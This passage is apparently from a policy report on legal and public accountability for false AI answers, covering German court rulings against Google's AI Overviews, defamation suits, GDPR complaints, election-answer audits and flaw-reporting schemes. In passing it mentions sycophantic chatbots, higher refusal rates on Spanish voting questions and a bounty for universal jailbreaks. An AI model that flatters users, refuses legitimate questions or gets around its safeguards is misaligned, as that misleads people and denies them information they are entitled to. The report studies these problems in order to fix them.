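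The side effects also reach every user. OpenAI said that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than its predecessors, but some people had become attached to the older models and objected when OpenAI removed them. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argues that users should get at least several months to phase out a model unless it risks catastrophic harm. That would be kind to most users, but it would also keep a flattering model available for longer to the people most susceptible to it.

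Repairing factual errors can bring the same economies of scale if a provider fixes a type of error instead of a single claim. Google's summaries seem to have contained the same type of error about Wolf River and the Munich publishers. Software that compared each sentence of a summary with the summary's sources might have caught both errors, along with similar ones about firms that never found out.

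## Lawsuits and official complaints over false AI statements

In May 2026 a German court held Google responsible for what its AI Overviews had claimed about two Munich publishers. The court reasoned that Google could have compared the AI summaries with their sources but had not done so, even after the publishers complained. Software that made this comparison might have spared the publishers a court case. The judgment also records in unusual detail what it takes to complain to an AI provider.

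Courts and regulators can make it expensive for AI providers to ignore a false answer. So far they have mostly helped people who were named in the answer and had a lawyer, and few false answers involve such a person.

### Sixteen weeks in Munich

One of the publishers owns 12 brands and sells their books and magazines through an online shop, Verlagshaus24. The other, its subsidiary, publishes under the name GeraMond. When someone typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". Searches with that word brought up AI Overviews that accused the publishers of luring customers into unwanted subscriptions and linked them to unrelated companies. The dates below come from the official judgment, LG München I (2026).

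| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 and 26 January | Two searches bring up the false summaries |
| 2 February | The publishers' lawyer complains to Google by letter and email. Google replies that it can't process a complaint sent to that email address and points to an online form, so the lawyer complains again on the form |
| 10 February | Another search brings up a similar summary |
| 24 February | Google asks for more information |
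| 23 April | The court hears the case |
| 28 May | The court forbids Google to repeat most of the claims |

The lawyer had to send the same complaint by three routes, and Google took 22 days to ask its first question. A shopkeeper without a lawyer might well have given up after the reply to the email.

Google argued that the complaint had not revealed an obvious violation, because Google could not know whether the publishers were connected with the other companies. It also submitted negative customer reviews as evidence. The publishers answered with a sworn statement that no connection existed, and the court accepted this for its preliminary ruling. Google had to show that the other damaging factual claims were probably true, and it could not. The German rules made the publishers' task easier than that of Wolf River Electric, whose lawyers had prepared to prove a negative by going through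 Google's sources one at a time.

The publishers won but still had to pay some of the costs, because the court had rejected two of their requests. Google had to pay 80% of the court fees and 80% of the publishers' legal costs. Each publisher had to pay 10% of the court fees, 10% of Google's legal costs and the remaining 20% of its own. One of the rejected requests concerned the claim that the publishers worked with a particular debt collector. The court thought this claim too harmless to make Google prove it, and the publishers had not disproved it.

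Google's output changed before the judgment. Searches for the shop and "scam" began to return summaries with a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company that appears in similar contexts. This was a better correction than simply removing the text. Google attributed the change to a revision through machine learning. But the court found that Google had not checked the disputed summary against its sources even after the publishers complained, so the complaint may not have caused the improvement.

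### Why the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements

Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, requires the operator of an ordinary search engine to act only after someone has told it about an obvious violation. The rule is lenient because an operator can't check every page on the web, and people would struggle to use the internet without search engines. Google argued that AI Overviews deserved the same treatment because they only display other people's information.

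The Munich court disagreed. An AI Overview answers the question in its own words and under its own headings. One disputed summary began by confirming that the shop was known for dubious business practices and ended with advice on what customers should do. The court gave most weight to the fact that some accusations appeared on none of the linked pages. The first page Google cited, a law firm's article, did not mention the publishers. The court attributed the answers to Google because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms.

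The reasons for leniency did not apply either. People can search the web without AI summaries, and Google can compare a summary with its sources without contacting the site owners. The lenient rule would also have left the publishers without adequate legal protection. They could not sue the owners of the linked pages, because those owners had never made the accusations. Google would also have been free to ignore any falsehood that took some effort to confirm.

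At the hearing, Google's lawyers argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links to check. The court replied that press law holds a publisher liable for a headline that makes a complete statement, even if the article inside would correct the impression, because many people read only the front page. The summaries likewise made sense by themselves and made "no reference to other possible interpretations or even to any unreliability" (Munich Regional Court I, 2026, translated). The court added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link. Evidence that AI Overviews sharply reduce clicks on ordinary search results supports the court's view.

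The court also gave little weight to Google's freedom of expression. Some of the disputed claims were opinions, which German law protects more strongly than false statements of fact. But these opinions were based on false facts, and the court described them as the result of an algorithm, not of anyone's conviction.

### Why removing the text was not enough

Google argued that the publishers no longer needed an order because the disputed summaries had disappeared. The court decided that they might come back. Such disputes in Germany usually end when the defendant signs an undertaking to pay a penalty if it repeats the claims, but Google had not signed one. Google itself said that the summaries vary, so its algorithms might produce the old accusations again.

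A promise backed by a penalty suits language models well because a provider may not know whether its model will still give a false answer after a repair. A newspaper, by contrast, can normally correct a false sentence on its website by deleting it. The penalty makes the provider bear the risk that its repair won't last, which gives it a reason to keep checking.

Google similarly faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, but only for breaches after the order. For the weeks before the judgment, it had to pay only legal costs. A provider that expects few people to go to court can therefore save money by ignoring all complaints except those that lead to an order.

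### The appeal and other German rulings

Google told the technology site The Decoder in June 2026 that the "overwhelming majority" of AI Overviews are accurate and that they reflect information on the web. It also repeated the argument that people can verify the answers (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). Google later announced that it would appeal the ruling, saying the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and not the basic way AI Overviews display web content (The Decoder, *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview*). The appeal still appears to be undecided.

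A Berlin court sided with Google four days after the Munich judgment. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two cases, explains that the Berlin court saw AI summaries as another form of search result, which users understand to come from other people's websites. But that case concerned trademarks and unfair competition. A court could, without contradicting itself, decide that a summary is not Google's advertising and hold Google responsible for a summary that falsely accuses someone of fraud.

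A Frankfurt court had taken a similar position to the one in Munich in September 2025. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the Frankfurt court accepted in principle that a false AI Overview could be unlawful, but dismissed the case because the summary was not false.

In September 2026 a court in Aachen followed the Munich court in a case about AI Mode, a part of Google's search in which an AI writes longer answers. Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, describes how a doctor learned from a colleague on 28 August that a search for his name brought up a criminal conviction, a suspension from work and several employment lawsuits, all of which concerned another former professor. The doctor wrote to Google the same day to explain the mix-up, and Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's warning on 15 September also had no effect, and differently worded searches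 produced similar texts. On 24 September the court banned the three versions that the doctor had challenged.

He got his order in 27 days, much faster than the publishers, but he too needed a lawyer and a sworn statement. Google had evidently received his complaint and decided not to act on it, so an easier form would not have helped him. Pfitzer advises people in his position to save screenshots with the search term, date and time, because the answer may change before they need to prove what it said.

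The Aachen court thought Google could easily have checked the statements. It reasoned that Google's own AI would have identified them as false if given the doctor's objections. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment with planted errors gives this some support, but it included no mistaken objections. A sycophantic model might also agree with a convicted fraudster who denied the conviction, so a provider would do better to have the model compare the answer with its sources than to ask it whether the complainant is right.

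### Cases in the United States and Australia

Elsewhere, the five best-known disputes over false AI answers have led to a settlement, a correction and several years of litigation, but no award of damages, according to *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026). This summary comes from 報新聞, a Taiwanese news outlet that also sells online reputation management services. The table shows the status of each case on 15 November 2026. A dash means that neither 報新聞 nor the trade publication Claims Journal covers the point in its reports on the case.

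| Case | Notice before the lawsuit | Did the output change? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | — | — | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Meta | — | — | Settled in August 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Google | — | — | A judge let it proceed on 24 July 2026 |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google | Yes, through Google's own tools | The claim still appeared in November 2025 | In a Minnesota state court, with no known ruling on the merits |
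| Brian Hood and OpenAI | Yes, a lawyer's letter with a 28-day deadline | Yes | Hood never sued |

The American radio host Mark Walters lost his lawsuit against OpenAI in Georgia. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint, and the answer falsely described Walters as a gun-rights group's treasurer who had embezzled its money. The court found that the journalist had not believed this, and that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken it as fact. It also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent or that he was harmed. These reasons would have mattered much less in the Munich case, where the publishers did not have to prove negligence or a lost sale because they asked only for an order to stop the statements.

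The Walters ruling does not mean that a warning label protects a provider from every claim. In *Large Libel Models* (The Volokh Conspiracy), the law professor Eugene Volokh argues that a newspaper could not call a man a child molester and escape liability by adding that the report might be inaccurate. The person a chatbot accuses has not accepted its terms, even if its users have. Walters had difficulty because the only known reader of the answer had reason to doubt it and checked it. By contrast, Wolf River says its former customers believed what they read and cancelled their contracts.

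Wolf River cited $388,000 in cancelled contracts when it sued, but a letter served with the lawsuit put its losses from the false claim at $24.7 million for 2024, according to 報新聞. If a court accepted even a small part of that figure, Google would have a stronger reason to act on the next complaint than the German order gives it. However, Wolf River might lose, and even if it won, it would have to wait years for the money.

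Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely claimed he took part in the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. In August the two sides announced a settlement under which Starbuck would advise Meta on political bias and hallucinations. They did not publish the amount. Starbuck was already known for online campaigns against large companies such as Walmart, and few other people with the same complaint could expect a similar offer.

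Starbuck then sued Google over false answers, including accusations of sexual assault. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case, relying mostly on ordinary defamation law. Her ruling does not decide whether Google is liable. Starbuck also alleges that Google deliberately built a bias against him into its model, and says he learned this from the chatbot. Adams thought it too early to rule out that an AI could examine its own programming. The chatbot's statement looks like weak evidence, since GPT-4o and GPT-5 have given opposite descriptions of OpenAI's policy on training data.

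Hood, the Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a convicted criminal, never filed a suit but got the best result of the five. OpenAI corrected what the newer version of ChatGPT wrote about him, while the older version displayed an error message when asked about him. He had dropped his plan to sue by February 2024, mainly because of the cost. His lawyers' letter still got a result, unlike Wolf River's use of Google's tools, perhaps because OpenAI did not know he would decide against suing.

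### What a duty after notice would require

An AI company usually can't know in advance that its model will falsely accuse a particular person of a crime, but it can know once that person complains. Volokh bases his proposal on this difference in *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, published in The Volokh Conspiracy.

In Volokh's example, an AI program falsely says that a man, R.R., was federally prosecuted, and invents newspaper quotations to support the accusation. R.R. tells the company that the quotations do not exist. The company can confirm this with a search, then add the accusation to a list that a filter checks before each answer reaches a user. If the company does nothing and the program keeps repeating the accusation, the company either knows that it is false or is recklessly ignoring that possibility. This would meet even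 the "actual malice" standard that American public figures have to satisfy. Volokh compares the company to a newspaper that received tapes contradicting its story and never listened to them, which the US Supreme Court counted as deliberately avoiding the truth.

Volokh would require the company to take only reasonable steps, so it would not automatically be liable if a differently worded accusation got past the filter. He is also inclined to excuse it from investigating a real dispute, such as when a credible newspaper has made an accusation and its subject denies it. The duty would mainly cover statements with no source, which are the easiest to check.

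The Munich court also suggested that a provider might have to check an answer only after somebody complains, but it left the question open because the publishers had complained. It refused to limit the duty further to obvious violations. Grünecker thinks this part of the judgment could matter more to search companies than the question of whose statement a summary is, since it would require them to investigate complaints properly.

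A duty of this kind would raise the cost of ignoring a complaint above the £20 assumed earlier. If one complaint in 200 led to a lawsuit that cost £50,000 to defend, ignoring a complaint would cost an extra £250 on average. A £2,000 repair would then be justified after eight complaints instead of a hundred. These figures are invented, but they show why a provider may respond to a small risk of a lawsuit even if it never loses one.

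A provider could also avoid the duty by making notice harder to give. If its liability begins when it learns of an error, it benefits from leaving complaints unread, much as lawyers once advised newspapers to destroy internal memos about their mistakes. In Munich, Google told the publishers' lawyer that it could not process the email, but the court counted both the email and the online form as notice. A duty that begins with notice would need that rule everywhere, because otherwise the providers with the worst complaint channels would have the fewest legal duties.

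### Whether liability rewards suppression

Volokh's proposal would require a company to block a false accusation but not to replace it with the truth. He admits that a filter would block some harmless statements about the person and miss some versions of the accusation. A cautious provider might block the person's name altogether, as OpenAI did with the two law professors. Grünecker raises the same objection to the Munich ruling, warning that wider liability could encourage "overly restrictive content moderation".

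The objection is strongest for complaints that are hard to judge. Suppose a businessman with a real fraud conviction tells a provider that the conviction belongs to someone else with the same name. Checking might take an employee an hour, while blocking the chatbot's statement takes a minute. Blocking it also carries almost no legal risk, because nobody is likely to sue over a true statement that a chatbot left out, so the provider has a financial reason to believe him. People who want to hide an accurate record would soon learn to complain, and the public would lose information without knowing it.

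Providers can correct a false answer instead of suppressing it. Google's new summaries distinguished the Munich publisher from the dubious company, and OpenAI's newer model described Hood correctly. Both changes help readers and reduce the risk of another complaint. But a few disputes that reached the news aren't enough to establish how providers handle ordinary complaints, which they may settle by removing the answer before anyone hears about it.

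American retraction statutes limit the damages a publisher owes if it corrects a story promptly. A legislature could adapt them to give an AI provider more protection for replacing a false answer with a sourced true one than for only blocking it. This would reduce the incentive to block answers instead of correcting them. The court or regulator would still need a way to confirm that the new answer appeared for different wordings of the question.

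### Data-protection complaints

European data-protection law also lets people complain about false statements that haven't damaged their reputation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. A wrong birthday can therefore violate the GDPR, although nobody could sue for libel over it. Complaining to a regulator is free, and the regulator has investigative powers that the complainant lacks.

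The privacy group noyb has used this law against OpenAI twice. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian regulator about a public figure's date of birth, which OpenAI had said it could not correct. In March 2025 it complained to the Norwegian regulator about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, the man ChatGPT had falsely described as a murderer. By then the Austrian complaint had passed to the Irish regulator, which told the news site TechCrunch that month that it was still handling the complaint, eleven months after noyb filed it.

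By the time of the second complaint, ChatGPT's new access to the web had apparently stopped it from making the murder claim, so Holmen got help before any regulator ruled. The complaint could still matter to other people, because a regulator might decide whether a provider can comply with the law by hiding a false statement that may remain in the model.

OpenAI now accepts requests to remove personal data from ChatGPT's answers, including from people without an account. 報新聞 reports that requesters must explain why the information is wrong and have proof of identity ready, and that OpenAI decides case by case. The form should be much cheaper to use than a lawyer's letter. But it offers removal, so a successful request might only replace a false answer with no answer.

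Companies can't use this route because, as the Munich court noted, the GDPR protects only natural persons. That excluded the publishers and would exclude a firm like Wolf River. The court also found that under the European Union's AI Act, the publishers could only complain to a market surveillance authority. Such a complaint would not have replaced their right to sue.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

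The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices without waiting for a lawsuit. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. The inquiry began that summer. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

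Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design. These investigative steps don't establish that either company broke the law.

Although the inquiry does not seem to be mainly about factual errors, it matters here because an agency with subpoena powers can obtain records that individual users can't, including any that show how often people complained about a fault and what the company did next. An inquiry is therefore better suited than a libel suit to behavioural errors such as sycophancy, which appear only across many conversations. But the FTC chooses its own targets, and a user who reports a false answer can't force it to act.

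### Errors that leave nobody to sue

Google's misleading AI Overviews about liver blood tests defamed no one and contained no personal data. A reader who delayed treatment because of them might have a claim for the injury, but would have to prove that the summary caused it. Readers who were misled but not harmed would have no claim.

The table shows roughly which false answers the two main European routes cover.

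| False answer | Defamation claim | GDPR complaint |
|---|---|---|
| A named person has a criminal conviction | Yes | Yes |
| A named person's birthday is wrong | No | Yes |
| A named company defrauds its customers | Yes | No |
| A named company closes at noon on Fridays | Usually not | No |
| A blood test has the wrong normal range | No | No |

The last row probably covers far more errors than the first. The Decoder cites an analysis that the AI company Oumi did for the New York Times, in which AI Overviews answered 91% of questions correctly. At Google's scale, the remaining 9% would amount to millions of wrong answers every hour. Courts could not handle even a tiny fraction of them, and most are about subjects such as history, medicine or tax rather than a person or company that could sue.

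Liability can still help with these errors indirectly. If Google feared another Munich case and built software to compare every summary with its sources, the software would also catch some unsupported medical claims. But if Google applied stricter checks only to answers that accuse a named person or company, the blood-test summary would stay the same. These narrower checks are cheaper and cover nearly all of the legal risk, so defamation law alone gives Google little reason to check every summary.

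Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, propose a legal duty to tell the truth that would not depend on there being a victim. They call confident answers that contain small inaccuracies, oversimplifications or bias "careless speech", and argue that these do more harm over time than obvious hallucinations because even experts may not notice them. They reviewed European law on defamation, privacy, discrimination and public safety, and found that none of these areas cleanly covers this harm. Existing duties to tell the truth mostly bind particular professions, sectors or state institutions.

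They would require providers of general-purpose models to reduce careless speech, to align their products more closely with the truth through open and democratic processes, and to draw on a wider range of sources. The legal precedent they found most promising was the Federal Court of Justice's 2013 ruling that Google could be liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions. The Munich court has since gone further, but only for people and companies that an answer harms.

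A duty to tell the truth raises difficulties that a libel case mostly avoids. The Munich court had to decide whether two publishers were connected with other companies, which a sworn statement could settle. A regulator enforcing the wider duty would have to judge whether a summary of a disputed historical event had oversimplified it. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that eliminating such errors in advance would require an exhaustive and widely accepted body of knowledge to test against. Governments might also use the duty to punish answers they dislike. A narrower duty, requiring only that a summary's factual claims appear in the sources it cites, would avoid much of this difficulty.

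Even that version would need someone to look for violations. The Aachen doctor knew he had no criminal conviction, but a reader who believes a false blood-test range has no reason to report it.

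## Outside testing, flaw reports and staff objections as pressure on AI developers

A doctor who knows the normal range for a blood test can spot when an AI gives a false range that a patient would believe. Journalists, nonprofits and academics increasingly check AI answers against facts they already know, so finding an error no longer depends on an ordinary user noticing it and complaining. Developers still decide whether to fix these errors.

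### Seven chatbots and the midterm elections

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, a nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good paid for a test of what AI products tell voters. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that researchers had collected 151,872 answers by late October. The researchers took their questions word for word from popular Google autocomplete suggestions. The answers came from ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google Search features, AI Overviews and AI Mode.

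In a sample of October's answers about how to vote, 13.9% contained a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline or skip a required step. About one in three of Claude's answers contained wrong or outdated facts, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. The other four products averaged about 7%, assuming the sample contained equal numbers of answers from each product. These differences put more pressure on a developer than the overall average does, because they show that rivals can answer the same questions correctly.

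NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) included two companies' responses to the nonprofit's test. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the interface for software developers rather than the one voters see. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web interface. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

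Microsoft's statement suggests that a public test can lead to a repair, but it doesn't show that the test prompted the work or that the answers got better. Checking the answers would require asking Copilot the same questions again. The nonprofit planned a final report with data up to election day, which might help settle the matter. Any improvement may also have come too late for many people, since registration deadlines in many states fall in October.

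OpenAI had made a broader change by 20 October, when ChatGPT was using information on deadlines and polling places from Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles it with state and local officials, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). This kind of repair can remove thousands of errors that nobody has reported, but not all of them. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), the Washington Post asked six chatbots for a guide to the ballot at an address in every American county. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist, and the chatbots failed to name the address's congressional district 48% of the time. OpenAI and Anthropic had both promoted partnerships for trusted election information, though the Post may have run some of its tests before ChatGPT's update. Many of the errors came from websites that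 appeared to be partly AI-generated.

A test can also reward a developer for the wrong fix. Gardner reports that 32% of voting questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A test that counted only false statements would have scored these outcomes as successes, even though voters didn't get the information they asked for.

### Whether repeated tests show improvement

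Several other groups have tested AI answers to election questions. *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (Proof News) describes a 2024 test in which a panel judged the answers. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) covers a study by the company Forum AI, and *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports on another study from September.

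| Test | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Proof News, 2024 | Most of the testers rated the answer inaccurate | About half |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Study reported by Nix, September 2026 | Incomplete or outdated | Nearly a third |
| Gardner, October 2026 | Wrong or outdated on a stated fact | 13.9% |

The testers used different questions, products and definitions of failure, so the drop in rates from the top of the table to the bottom is not evidence of progress. Forum AI also reported that 90% of election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, so a single study can yield very different headlines. States United's *AI and Elections*, a study of ChatGPT and Google's AI before the midterms, did find that accuracy was improving, though the answers were still incomplete and inconsistent.

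The BBC provides a better comparison because it tested news answers twice. It published its first study in February 2025 and its second in October 2025, with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. According to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, on the trade site Journalism.co.uk, 45% of these answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major inaccuracies. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

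Those figures come from many broadcasters, so they can't be compared with the BBC's first study. When EBU and BBC researchers looked only at the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant problem had fallen from 51% to 37%. Around half of Gemini's answers still had one, as did about a third of the answers from each of the other three products.

Bad publicity may have contributed to this drop, but developers were also releasing better models and changing how their products search the web, and the BBC had no comparison group to separate these causes. In a future round, testers could create one by publishing the faults they found in answers to a randomly chosen half of their questions and keeping the other half secret. If answers to the published half improved more by the next round, publicity would be the likely reason. This design would also show whether a developer had patched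 the published questions but not similar ones.

Publicity has not always been followed by improvement. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, repeatedly tested whether chatbots would repeat false claims in the news. They did so 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters*. NewsGuard also found that the rate at which they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero over the same year. The chatbots both debunked and repeated more false claims than before, so developers seem to have given up some caution to make the products more useful. In August 2026, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, an experiment with NewsGuard, found that popular chatbots mostly pushed back against false narratives from foreign states, and that AI summaries in search results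 did so less often. This experiment covered a narrower subject, so it does not show that the earlier rise in repeated false claims had reversed.

One-off tests also miss errors that come and go. The title of Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report in a planned series, illustrates the problem. The EBU (2025) has been looking for ways to continue its research on a rolling basis, and *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) argues that policymakers and the public need continuous monitoring to have a say in how AI affects politics. A developer that expects the same testers to return next month has a stronger reason to make lasting repairs.

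### A standard way to report a flaw

Public tests cover subjects that testers choose. An outsider who happens to find a serious fault has no such platform. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes two usual outcomes, neither of which ensures a repair: the person emails the developer and hears nothing more, or posts the fault on social media and shames the company in public.

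Researchers at Stanford, MIT and a dozen other institutions have proposed a system for reporting AI flaws, modelled on software security, where companies often welcome reports from well-meaning hackers. Reporters would fill in a standard form with the details a developer needs to reproduce the fault and judge its urgency. They would also follow good-faith rules, such as not harming users and protecting their privacy. Filling in the form takes much more effort than clicking a thumbs-down, but the intended reporters are willing to do it.

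Outside testers currently take a risk when they test a product, because many AI companies' terms restrict them from probing the models. The researchers want companies to promise not to sue good-faith testers or ban their accounts. Such a promise would make it less risky for the people best able to find faults to report them, and it would place little burden on an honest developer.

The most ambitious part of the proposal is a shared Disclosure Coordination Center, which would keep a public list of known flaws and developers' responses to them. Models with similar training data or designs often have the same flaws, so a report about one chatbot could alert the developers of others. The list would also put some pressure on developers that ignored reports. MediaBugs tried something similar for newspapers and failed to attract readers, but a list of AI flaws might do better if companies consulted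 it before buying a model.

In April 2025 most of the plan had yet to be put into practice, but the researchers were building a prototype website for reports and talking to partners about a pilot of the centre. Shayne Longpre, who co-led the work, said it "can't just be a framework on paper".

Some AI developers pay outsiders bounties for finding flaws, but mostly for security holes and ways around safeguards rather than false answers. OpenAI opened a bug bounty for security holes in April 2023. The rules at launch excluded the content of the model's answers because, OpenAI said, such problems were not discrete bugs it could directly fix. In August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a method of getting past a model's safeguards across many dangerous subjects. Neither scheme would have paid for a report of a false statement such as the lawsuit against a solar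 company that Google's AI invented. A developer that paid for every false sentence would also attract people who provoked errors on purpose or reported the same error in many wordings.

### Pooling reports until they show a pattern

Some faults can't be identified from a single report. If a parent reports that a chatbot gave bad advice about a child's fever, the developer can't tell from that report whether the error was a rare slip or a regular failure. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting reports about one AI system over time and acting when they reveal a pattern. The developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body could run the scheme, and would decide in advance what pattern triggers a response and what the response will be.

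Telling a pattern from chance is the hard part. An analyst who runs an ordinary statistical test after every new report will eventually get a false alarm, because each test can produce one. Dai and colleagues give one of their earlier methods as an example. It is a sequential hypothesis test, which limits the probability of a false alarm however often the analyst checks the data.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows the idea. Suppose questions about children's health make up 10% of a chatbot's use, so they should produce about 10% of the error reports if the chatbot is no worse on that subject. The analyst wants to know whether the true share is closer to 20%. The score starts at 1. Each report about children's health multiplies it by 0.2/0.1, which is 2, and every other report multiplies it by 0.8/0.9, about 0.89. After *n* reports, of which *k* concern children's health, the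 score is

2^*k* × (0.8/0.9)^(*n* − *k*).

The analyst raises the alarm if the score reaches 20. If the true share is 10%, the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, even if reports arrive for years. If 12 of the first 50 reports concern children's health, the score is about 47 and the developer should investigate. If the true share is 20%, the alarm would typically come after around 70 reports.

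An analyst who doesn't know which subject will cause trouble has to watch many at once. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% across 100 subjects, the analyst could raise the threshold from 20 to 2,000. It would then take around 170 reports to trigger an alarm. A popular chatbot could collect that many in an afternoon, but a small medical product might need years.

A bigger difficulty is that the test assumes users report errors on every subject at the same rate. If worried parents are twice as likely to complain, nearly 20% of reports will concern children's health even if the chatbot answers those questions as well as any others. Dai and colleagues' earlier method deals with this by assuming a limit on how much reporting rates can differ. A generous limit prevents false alarms but also hides moderate faults. People could also organise large numbers of false reports, as they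 already do with online reviews. No statistical method can recover reports that users never send because a flattering chatbot has kept them content.

#### What pooling has achieved elsewhere

The proposal's main model is VAERS, the American system for reporting vaccine side effects. Its analysts compare how often people report a side effect after a particular vaccine with how often they would expect it. After doctors noticed cases of heart inflammation following Covid-19 vaccination, analysis of VAERS reports helped show that the added risk was concentrated among younger men. Dai and colleagues think that breaking the reports down by age and sex from the start would have confirmed this sooner.

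The US consumer finance regulator, by contrast, passes each complaint in its database to the bank concerned and requires a response, so the person who complained gets an answer. But Dai and colleagues knew of no enforcement action or law that had come from analysing the complaints together, even though academics had found worrying trends in them. Publishing the complaints did have some effect, since mortgage applications fell at banks with more complaints. An AI provider that copied only the complaint database might answer thousands of people about the same fault without noticing the pattern. If it copied only VAERS, it would find patterns but leave individuals without a reply.

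Twitter users informally pooled their complaints about the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Likes and reposts gathered similar examples until OpenAI could hardly miss them. Dai and colleagues contrast this with Reddit threads in which people described relatives who had developed spiritual delusions while using ChatGPT. Those accounts did not lead to a comparable public response from OpenAI. The problem they described was harder, since reverting to an earlier version of the model would not have fixed it, but the accounts also reached readers as separate personal stories.

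Mozilla used a browser extension to collect reports of YouTube recommendations that people regretted watching. It found that non-English speakers had the worst experience. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm because of the study. Dai and colleagues note that many reporting schemes run by outsiders depend on grants and stop when the money runs out. As of June 2025, they knew of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for an AI system.

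A pooled scheme would have done little for Wolf River Electric, because one company's reports about one false claim would not stand out among millions. A standard flaw report suits this kind of error, since a single report with evidence is enough to establish that the lawsuit did not exist. Pooling is appropriate for behavioural errors such as sycophancy.

### What happened when finding flaws became cheap

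Software security had standard reports, bounties and public records of flaws long before chatbots existed. In 2026, AI made those flaws much easier to find. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that AI has found in software. In a critical review of the ledger, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4% of the total had a recorded fix.

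The figure is a snapshot, so some of the other 4,866 flaws may have been reported recently, and maintainers may have fixed some without anyone updating the ledger. It still shows that lowering the cost of finding flaws does not fund the work of repairing them. Companies with large security teams can move faster. Krebs on Security reported that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any full year before 2026.

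AI developers could soon face a similar flood of reports about false answers. Gardner's researchers found at least one clear factual error in 5.1% of the answers in their October sample. If that rate held for all 151,872 answers, one nonprofit could have sent developers about 7,700 reports. One person spending ten minutes on each would need nearly 1,300 hours to check them.

The maintainers in Anthropic's ledger look after many separate programs, and each flaw may need its own fix. AI developers have an advantage because thousands of wrong voting answers might come from a few causes, such as an out-of-date page that several chatbots cite, and fixing one cause could remove all the errors it produces. Grouping reports by cause would therefore save developers far more work than answering the reports in the order they arrived.

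AI developers also have less reason to fix flaws than software companies have to fix security holes. If a company leaves a known security hole open, criminals may use it to rob its customers. A voter who misses a deadline because of a chatbot may never find out why, and is unlikely to cost the developer anything. Longpre points out that software companies once didn't want to hear about security bugs either, which is encouraging, but they changed their minds while attacks were making it costly to ignore bugs. AI developers would need some other source of pressure, such as recurring public tests or customers who refuse to buy a model with a long list of unresolved flaws.

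### Does any AI company have an ombudsman?

No major AI developer appears to have a post with the powers and protection of a newspaper ombudsman to handle complaints about its models' answers. Aaronson and Moreno studied four developers and could not find even a named contact for users' concerns on the companies' websites.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy provides for a Responsible Scaling Officer, to whom staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy. But the officer is an Anthropic employee, takes reports from staff, not the public, and deals with safeguards against catastrophic risks. A false statement about a solar company, for example, would be outside the role.

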